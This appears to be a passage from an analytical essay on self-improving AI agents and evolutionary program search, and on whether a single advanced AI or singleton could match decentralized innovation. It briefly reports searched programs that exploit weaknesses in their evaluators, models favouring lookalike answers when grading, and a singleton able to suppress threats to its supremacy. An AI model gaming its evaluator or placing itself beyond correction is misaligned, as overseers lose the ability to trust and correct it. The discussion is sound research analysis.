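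All four take their names or their methods from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most programs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it draws an agent from its archive. That agent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen as parents and those with many offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance of being chosen.

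After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. The best agent had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at a task and chose among them. When the researchers switched to a newer language model, these changes raised its score from 19 to 59.5 percent.

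A good agent doesn't always have good descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its descendants have solved only 12 of 40. Agent B has solved 5 of 10, and its descendants 28 of 40. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to pick A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick B, because B and its descendants have solved 66 percent of their tasks, compared with 36 percent for A and its descendants.

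In both systems, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent what kind of improvement to look for. In *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that procedure part of the code an agent can rewrite. This matters outside programming, where being good at the task does not make an agent good at changing its own code. One of their tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The first agent scored zero, largely because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and the best final agents typically got 71 percent right.

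*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) changes the evidence an agent works from. Earlier systems usually show an agent one failed attempt at one task. This system sometimes shows the agent two attempts at different tasks, so that the agent can look for a shared weakness. At other times, it shows the agent how another agent, from a different branch of the family tree, handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the two attempts suggests what to fix.

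| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | Scores before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and working methods | Language model, tests, archive rules, procedure for choosing improvements | SWE-bench: 20.0% to 50.0%; Polyglot: 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and working methods | Language model, tests, rule for choosing parents | SWE-bench: 68.3% to 73.3%; Polyglot: 50.8% to 77.9% |
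| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for choosing improvements | Language models, tasks, scoring, rule for choosing parents | Paper review: 0 to 71.0%; Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and working methods | Language model, tests, rules for choosing parents and evidence | SWE-bench: 68.3% to 78.3%; Polyglot: 50.8% to 93.2% |

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The rows for the Huxley and Mendel machines come from Liu and colleagues, who gave both the same language model, starting agent and number of tests. On Polyglot, the hyperagents ran with the same settings as the Darwin machine, and the two systems gained similar amounts. Comparisons between other rows mean little, because those systems used different models and selections of tasks. The Mendel machine's starting score on SWE-bench was higher than the Darwin machine's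 final score, mostly because language models had improved in the meantime.

*Hyperagents* also tested whether an agent can learn to improve itself in general. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control and moved them to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds of search, the best agent still scored zero with the original improvement procedure but reached 62 percent with the evolved one, even though it started from the original task code. The evolved procedure kept records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong.

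Over 200 rounds, however, agents that started from scratch reached 61 percent and those with the evolved procedure reached 64 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The evolved procedure seems mainly to have saved time.

The unchanged language model also limits how much a better scaffold can help. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a model rewrite its own scaffold for several text-based games. Its progress rose by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, a simple instruction-following game, but did not rise in NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. The model made so little progress in NetHack that it could learn almost nothing from its scores.

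### What happens without the archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved less without its archive. It also improved less when the original agent made every modification, which meant that better agents could not use their new abilities to improve the next ones. *Hyperagents* repeated both tests on two tasks outside programming, with five runs of each version. The table gives median scores on problems the agents had not seen during the search. In the second task, agents wrote the reward function used to train a simulated robot.

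| Task | First agent | Full system | Without the archive | Without changes to the improvement procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0 | 0.710 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.116 | 0.213 |

These large differences support keeping old versions, but they are weaker evidence for keeping a variety of them. In the version without an archive, each new agent replaced the last one even if it was worse, so the system lost both its variety and the ability to go back. A search that always returned to the best agent so far would also keep only one line of development, but it would recover from a bad change. Comparing the archive with that search would isolate the value of variety. The results also varied a lot from run to run, and at least one run without an archive reached 0.560 on paper review.

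The ancestry of the Darwin machine's best agent is better evidence on variety. Twice along that line, in rounds 4 and 56, a modified agent scored lower than its parent, but later agents built on it. A rule that always built on the highest-scoring agent would have abandoned both. The maze was similar, since the way out first led away from the exit. But this is one line of descent in one run, and a different line might have done as well without the drops in score.

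Experiments on program search had similar results. Assumpção and colleagues compared their full system with one that repeatedly gave the language model the original prompt and starting program, with nothing from earlier attempts. The full system did better on average on every problem and needed fewer tests. For packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. For 26 circles, a simpler kind of evolution needed more than twice as many tests to match the full system. Removing the groups sorted by features also made the results worse.

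Stored variety may be worth more if the branches can learn from one another. In tests on Polyglot, the full Mendel machine scored 93.2 percent, while a version without comparisons between branches scored 74.6 percent. The Huxley machine, which also lacks these comparisons, scored 77.9 percent. With about 60 tasks, the gap between the last two scores is only about two tasks, so small differences in these experiments mean little. The 11-task gap between the full Mendel machine and the version without comparisons is harder to attribute to luck, though it too comes from very few runs.

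*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) let agents from different branches share their experience in every round. It ranked potential parents by multiplying each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, a measure of how much the tasks it solves differ from those its nearest rivals solve. An agent with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.36 gets 0.24, so it ranks above an agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.16, which gets 0.20. With about the same number of agents, sharing raised the final SWE-bench score from 56.7 to 71.0 percent and the Polyglot score from 68.3 to 88.3 percent.

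Weng and colleagues argue that separate branches waste much of their variety because a useful discovery in one never reaches the others. The result fits Rosenstock and colleagues' recommendation that scientists share findings while making sure that somebody keeps working on less popular options. In this system, the selection rule ensures that less popular options still get explored.

### When simple sampling does as well

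Gideoni and colleagues present the strongest evidence against elaborate archives. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods a budget of $20 each per problem. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and equally bare prompts. The first simple method had the model write up to 2,000 programs independently and kept the best. The second had the model write 20 programs, then showed it three that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score, and had it write another 20. It repeated this for ten generations before starting afresh.

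Across the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and tied it on two, while sampling from earlier programs beat it on four and tied it on two. Sampling from earlier programs also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget. One of the study's three researchers works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, so the study is not an attack by a competitor.

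The simple methods also did well on other tasks, though less consistently. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. In ten machine-learning competitions, sampling from earlier programs matched or beat a specialized system on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. Programs in these competitions rarely ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to give both simple methods error messages and further attempts.

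The mathematical comparison is also limited because ShinkaEvolve was expensive to run, so each result comes from a single run. With a larger budget, a search that makes better use of its archive might outperform the other methods. But Gideoni and colleagues point to a later study of formal proofs in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each.

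The simple methods and ShinkaEvolve did badly on one problem, which asks how many spheres of equal size can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 592 to 593, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. The models usually built an arrangement from scratch instead of extending the best one known, even though mathematicians' existing arrangements were the most valuable starting point.

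These results are hard to reconcile with those of Assumpção and colleagues, who found that evolution clearly helped. The difference may be due to the language models used. Assumpção and colleagues concentrated their tests of separate components on a fairly small open model, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the simple methods. A better model produces more good programs at the first attempt, which leaves less for the archive to add. This explanation remains a guess because, although Assumpção and colleagues ran their system with six models, they did most of their component tests on the small one.

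Sampling from earlier programs also gives the search a memory. It did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and the same on three. Keeping some earlier work therefore seems useful, but carefully ranking and sorting it added little at this budget.

The records of complete runs suggest why. Pelleriti and colleagues traced the best program in each 100-round run back to its starting point and typically found a chain of only six steps in mathematics and four in programming contests. Most programs in a run were therefore not ancestors of the best program, though some may have helped as examples. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same branch. An archive that recorded failed changes more clearly might prevent some of this repetition.

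Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numbers, using Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose each test. With 24 tests, it matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. So once the search had found a good structure, deliberate optimization was a better way to tune the numbers. Much of the models' later search was spent on this tuning, which needs little variety.

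### Scores that reward luck

Any search that keeps the highest scorers will also keep some lucky ones. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with programs that control how a language model tackles mathematics competition questions, for example by asking it several times and comparing the answers. Each program's score came from 90 attempts at questions. If 50 programs each had a 40 percent chance of success on every attempt, their scores would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the highest score would be about 12 points above that program's true success rate.

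The programs that the searches chose lost more than ten points on a new set of questions. All of them did worse than a simple human-written rule of asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers retested the most promising programs before choosing one, independent sampling found a program about as good as that rule.

Running more trials can also produce programs that exploit a weakness in the evaluator. On programming-contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs on hidden tests, which the search had not used. On one problem, OpenEvolve, another open-source system, gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests. ShinkaEvolve lost about 1,600 on the same problem, even though its score on the visible tests had gone up. Keeping an archive doesn't prevent this, because programs enter it based on the same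 faulty scores.

### Who decides where to search

For one of the nine problems, changing the formulation helped more than any search method. The problem concerns a limit on how soon a function and its Fourier transform, which splits the function into waves, can both stop being negative. Mathematicians had used functions built from four components to show that a certain constant is at most 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept that formulation and improved the bound to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods got the same figure.

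Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight components and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. Every method they tried now reached 0.3482, again for $20.

| Step | Bound | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best result before AlphaEvolve | 0.3523 | |
| Search with four components | 0.3521 | 0.0002 |
| Search with eight components | 0.3482 | 0.0039 |

The second improvement is roughly 20 times the first. The researchers also made the results worse by banning circles with a radius above 0.1 from the packing problem. All three methods then stopped at exactly the same total, 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the ban.

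This limits what we can infer about independence from 2,000 separate samples. The samples were not copied from one another, but they all came from one model and had to fit one formulation. More samples could not have found a function with eight components, because the evaluator accepted only functions with four, and an archive that sorts programs by running time or length would not have helped. A useful outsider in this case was someone who questioned the formulation.

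In practice, people do much of the work of defining the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing a result that broke it, then rewrote the goal and started again. This is also trial and error, but the people who set the task do it, so published counts of the programs a system tried don't include it.

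Language models can in principle propose new formulations, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in most of these experiments. It is harder to decide which new formulation still answers the original question. A proof can often settle that in mathematics, but for a product or a safety test, someone has to judge whether the new goal is the one people wanted.

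## Could a single advanced AI supply enough independent variety from within?

In the Fourier problem, the biggest improvement came when people outside the search reformulated the problem. An agent with no rivals would have to create such outsiders itself. In a July 2026 essay, Beren leans towards thinking that it could, but leaves the question open.

The essay argues that many benefits of decentralization exist only because coordination is difficult, for instance because managers lobby for their own units. Better communication and well-aligned AI might remove these benefits, and with them much of Williamson's puzzle about the limits of firms. Two other benefits could remain even if every part of the agent were honest and shared one goal. Separate parties know about their own circumstances, and they explore in different directions.

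### Could one agent know what a market knows?

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. If shops wanted 1,200 pairs of boots at the current price and factories offered only 1,000, the board would raise the price and compare supply and demand again. Hayek replied that Lange had skipped the hard part by assuming that people's preferences and the available resources were known.

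Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that AI does not overcome Hayek's objection. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. You probably can't say until you are at an airport with a free water fountain nearby, or have just walked five miles in the heat. No database contains the answer beforehand, because the situation creates it.

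A shop can still find out by pricing the can and counting sales, and an AI running the shop could do the same. So the example shows that a planner needs trials with real customers, but not that the shops need different owners. Davidson also argues that AI learns only from past data and so cannot act as an entrepreneur. This claim is too strong now that AI systems have proved many new theorems, although new products have no equivalent of a proof checker.

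Daron Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate in June 2023 that the hope of AI making central planning efficient answers Hayek only superficially, because Hayek was also concerned with how an economy creates new information. He added that knowledge doesn't make a planner benevolent. Stalin knew enough about Ukraine in the early 1930s to extract its grain, and millions starved. Acemoglu also warned that AI could weaken the advantage of markets, because much of humanity might come to get its information from one model.

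Markets waste a lot too. Gmeiner and Harper report in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* that around 40 percent of new consumer products fail, well short of the "great majority" people often assume. About half of the American businesses that started in 2012 closed within five years. Gmeiner and Harper think markets have outperformed planners because losses quickly shut down bad projects. An AI planner would need its own way to detect waste, and bad data from one stage of production could spread errors through all the later ones.

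A recent simulation appears to favour the planner. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, generated artificial economies with 150 sectors and compared a central planner with two kinds of market. The planner estimates final demand *d* and calculates how much each sector must produce, including what other sectors will use up. If the matrix *A* lists the inputs needed per unit of output, total output *x* must satisfy

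$$x = Ax + d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = (I-A)^{-1}d.$$

Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity, and a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. To deliver 100 units of each to customers, the economy must produce about 112 units of steel and 122 of electricity.

The simulation scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption. Lower scores are better.

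| System | Average loss in ten economies | Average loss in five further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Market | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Market with more hedging and steadier prices | 0.268 | 0.270 |

The planner also won in all 100 additional economies, but Fernández Salguero's own audit shows that the setup heavily favored the planner. The program assigned 140 firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy without a firm, and no firm could enter an empty sector. The planner supplied every sector and knew the production matrix, which the market's firms did not use. The program also held the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

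Neither system in the study could discover a new product or production method, which is the study's most important omission for innovation. Innovation appeared only as a penalty that grew under simulated disruption. The study shows that arithmetic is no longer the obstacle to planning, since the basic calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, but it doesn't test whether a planner could find out what to put in the matrix.

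### Exploring on purpose

Random variety is easy to produce, as evolutionary algorithms show, but the years of directed work that a founder puts into one idea are harder to reproduce. To match this, a single agent would need parts that think separately for long periods and then share what they have learned. Merging too often would make the parts think alike, while staying apart too long might turn the single agent into several agents with their own goals. The islands in CodeEvolve strike this balance on a small scale, but the programs on them have no goals that could drift apart.

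The agent's evaluators would have to differ as well, because a shared evaluator could reject the same good idea wherever it came up. Suppose each evaluator overlooks 30 percent of good ideas, and the agent tries any idea that at least one evaluator likes. Ten evaluators with unrelated errors would miss almost nothing. Now suppose they also share a blind spot that hides a fraction *b* of good ideas from all of them. With *k* evaluators, the fraction that the agent misses is

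$$b + (1-b)\,0.3^k.$$

| Number of evaluators | Good ideas missed, no shared blind spot | Good ideas missed, *b* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | almost none | 10% |

Adding evaluators removes the errors they don't share, but the missed fraction never falls below 10 percent.

An agent that calculates well would fund many long shots, because a few large successes can pay for the failures. But it would turn down any project whose odds it badly underestimated, and it might never find out it was wrong. The doctors in Zollman's model had the same problem after they stopped prescribing the new drug.

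To guard against this, the agent could fund some rejected projects at random. If it tried 1 percent of them each year, any given project would have about a 40 percent chance of being tried within 50 years. At 5 percent a year, the chance would be 92 percent, but the agent would fund five times as many projects, most of which would fail. Random funding helps only if the agent recognizes a success. If the blind spot affects how it interprets results, it may run the right project and still discard it.

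A single agent would have one clear advantage over a market, because it could avoid duplicating work. If 100 firms each picked one of 100 approaches at random, they would try about 63 different ones on average, whereas one agent could try all 100. It would lose this advantage if its theories led it to wrongly rule out more than 37 of them. Real firms tend to crowd into the same few approaches, so the agent could wrongly rule out more than 37 and still try more than they would.

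In principle, a Bayesian agent could explore in the best possible way. It would assign a probability to each hypothesis on its list and choose the plan with the highest expected reward, including the value of what each trial would teach it. The full calculation is far too large to carry out, so any real agent would have to approximate it. The calculation also covers only the hypotheses on the list, and under deep uncertainty the right one may be missing.

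Beren identifies correlated failure as the central danger. An agent's picture of the world affects what it measures, and the measurements then seem to confirm that picture. As a remedy, Beren proposes an agent that deliberately avoids repeating its own lines of thought and keeps several evaluators, including some with different standards of value. Beren acknowledges that such an agent begins to resemble a decentralized system, but still leans towards thinking it would be sufficient, mainly because engineered systems have so often come to outperform natural ones. That record is encouraging, but in most of those cases engineers could learn from the outside world where they had gone wrong.

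### Can one model play every part?

Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that breakthroughs will come from teams of different AI systems rather than one superintelligent model. They don't think a single model can supply enough variety by criticizing its own work. If its training data left out a particular chemical interaction, its internal critics would generally have the same gap. Many large models route different inputs to different internal "experts", but developers train these together towards one objective, so they share blind spots too.

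Singer and Garzino Demo rely partly on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, and people who approach a problem differently tend to get stuck in different places. But the theorem assumes that for every answer short of the best, somebody in the available pool can improve on it. It is doubtful that the approaches available to a single agent would meet that condition.

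They suggest three ways to make AI agents differ. Developers can add randomness to a model's word choices, tell copies of it to reason as different people, such as an economist and a political theorist, or build agents with different data and architectures. They say that role-playing can bring the benefits of diversity even with one underlying model. This claim is hard to reconcile with their warning about internal critics. Role-playing can make a model use knowledge it would otherwise neglect, but only knowledge it already has.

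Their case rests on theory and history rather than on trials of AI teams. It also has little bearing on ownership, since one company could build and run the whole team. It therefore counts mainly against a uniform agent and is compatible with a sufficiently varied singleton.

### How alike are current AI models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models on multiple-choice tests and a job-applicant screening task. On one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures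 differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models grading other models' answers favoured those that resembled themselves. An agent that used copies of itself as evaluators might therefore prefer familiar ideas, even if nobody intended it to.

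Similarity also limits how many different ideas one model produces. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic, or 5 percent, remained. Yet in the final comparison, expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Individual ideas can therefore look original even when the whole set has little variety.

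Different models also converge on open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Across a wider set of questions, answers from different models had average similarity scores of 71 to 82 percent. The models were already choosing words with considerable randomness, so randomness, the least demanding of Singer and Garzino Demo's methods, evidently doesn't restore much variety.

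Changing the request can help more. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues asked models to give several answers at once and state how probable each one was. In creative writing, these answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers to direct requests. The researchers trace part of the sameness in models' answers to training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. The method recovers variety the model already has, so it can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

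These results come from models from 2025 or earlier, whose developers mostly rewarded accurate and agreeable answers rather than variety across many attempts. They are good evidence that running more copies of an ordinary model is a poor substitute for independent searchers, but much weaker evidence about an agent that could redesign itself.

A single advanced AI could train its parts on different data, give them different goals, and keep them from reading one another's work. It could also measure how often they made the same mistakes and rebuild those that were too alike. But it could detect shared mistakes only on questions whose answers it already knew. Parts that make different mistakes in known chemistry might still share an assumption about unexplored chemistry. Some agreement is also unavoidable among highly accurate parts, since they should agree about what is true. The AI would therefore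 need its parts to differ mainly where the evidence is still poor.

### Selection, rot and the singleton

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that design will replace competition. In his essay *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he argues that plans have often changed the details of history, but that competition and selection among species, cultures, nations and firms best explain most of its overall trends. Hopeful visions of the future usually depend on design instead, and the one he meets most often today is of a single AI that improves itself by reflection, has no internal conflicts and never faces competition.

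Hanson's main objection is that large, complex structures rot. In old software, for example, each repair adds complications until changing anything becomes slow and risky. In a market, a new company can replace one that has decayed. A world government strong enough to control competition would have no replacement, so Hanson expects it to decay slowly and take civilization down with it.

The examples of rot come from organizations and programs that people struggle to understand and can rarely rebuild. An agent that could inspect and rewrite all of its own parts might avoid much of this rot. However, it would have to judge which parts had decayed, and its judgment might have decayed too. Hanson's historical claim also applies only weakly to such an agent, because no past planner could redesign its own mind.

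In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) points out that a singleton need not be uniform. It could be a democratic world republic full of people pursuing different goals. A superintelligent machine could stay in the background, enforce a few rules, and use evolutionary algorithms to increase internal diversity. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and unimaginative just because large bureaucracies often are.

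He also notes that when one country adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. Soviet genetics eventually benefited from this kind of outside influence. A bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it, though a good one might maintain a range of societies to reduce the danger.

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Its internal societies could try new medicines, companies and forms of local government, and the singleton could copy whatever worked. But if the singleton's own basic assumptions were wrong, these societies could only try to persuade it, not replace it, and a mistaken agent may be a poor judge of arguments that it is mistaken. Bostrom weighs this loss against the benefits of avoiding arms races and other destructive competition, so a singleton that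 innovated less might still be worth having.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where innovation comes from

Whether one agent could get so far ahead depends partly on how innovations spread. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued about this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, mostly in blog posts from late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that one AI might improve itself until it was far more capable than anything else. He expected this to take weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, though in the debate he said that even two years would be fast enough for his argument.

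Hanson's test case was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group with the right insights could get far ahead of everyone else, this one should have. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

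Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the inventors' brains unchanged, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would use that improved thinking to find the next improvement. He also argued that adding minds is no substitute for a better one, since four chimpanzees do not equal one human.

Yudkowsky (2008) offers a precedent in *Surprised by Brains*, which imagines two observers arguing about early humans. One had seen only natural selection and insisted that any complex design needs millions of tests. The other answered that brains use abstraction to learn about untested designs from the few they test, so they can skip most of the search. People did go on to design complex machines within centuries, far less time than natural selection typically needs.

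This is a strong argument that foresight can replace many blind trials, but a weaker one for relying on a single mind, because the optimist in the dialogue predicts that thousands of brains will build on one another's work. The people who outpaced natural selection were also numerous and constantly copied one another.

Hanson thought that copying mattered most, because being first had brought a smaller share of the gains as copying became easier. The advance that made humans special could not pass to chimpanzees, so humans spread at the expense of other species. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and through their neighbours copying them. In the Industrial Revolution, the first regions to industrialise gained a lead but still needed trade with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects were more like separate species, because if two AIs had different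 designs, each would store what it learned in a form the other could not use.

The record since 2008 supports parts of both positions. Hanson said an AI would need to inherit a vast amount of human knowledge, and language models do learn from enormous collections of text. But he was sympathetic to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. General learning methods proved far more successful, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on learning. So far, no single project has left all the others behind. Singer and Garzino Demo list leading models that seven companies released between April 2025 and March 2026.

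Those companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's comparison to separate species. Methods and data spread easily between AI developers, as Hanson expected. This makes it harder for one agent to pull ahead. It also weakens the case for having many developers, because separately owned models that learn from similar data may have much the same blind spots as copies of a single model.
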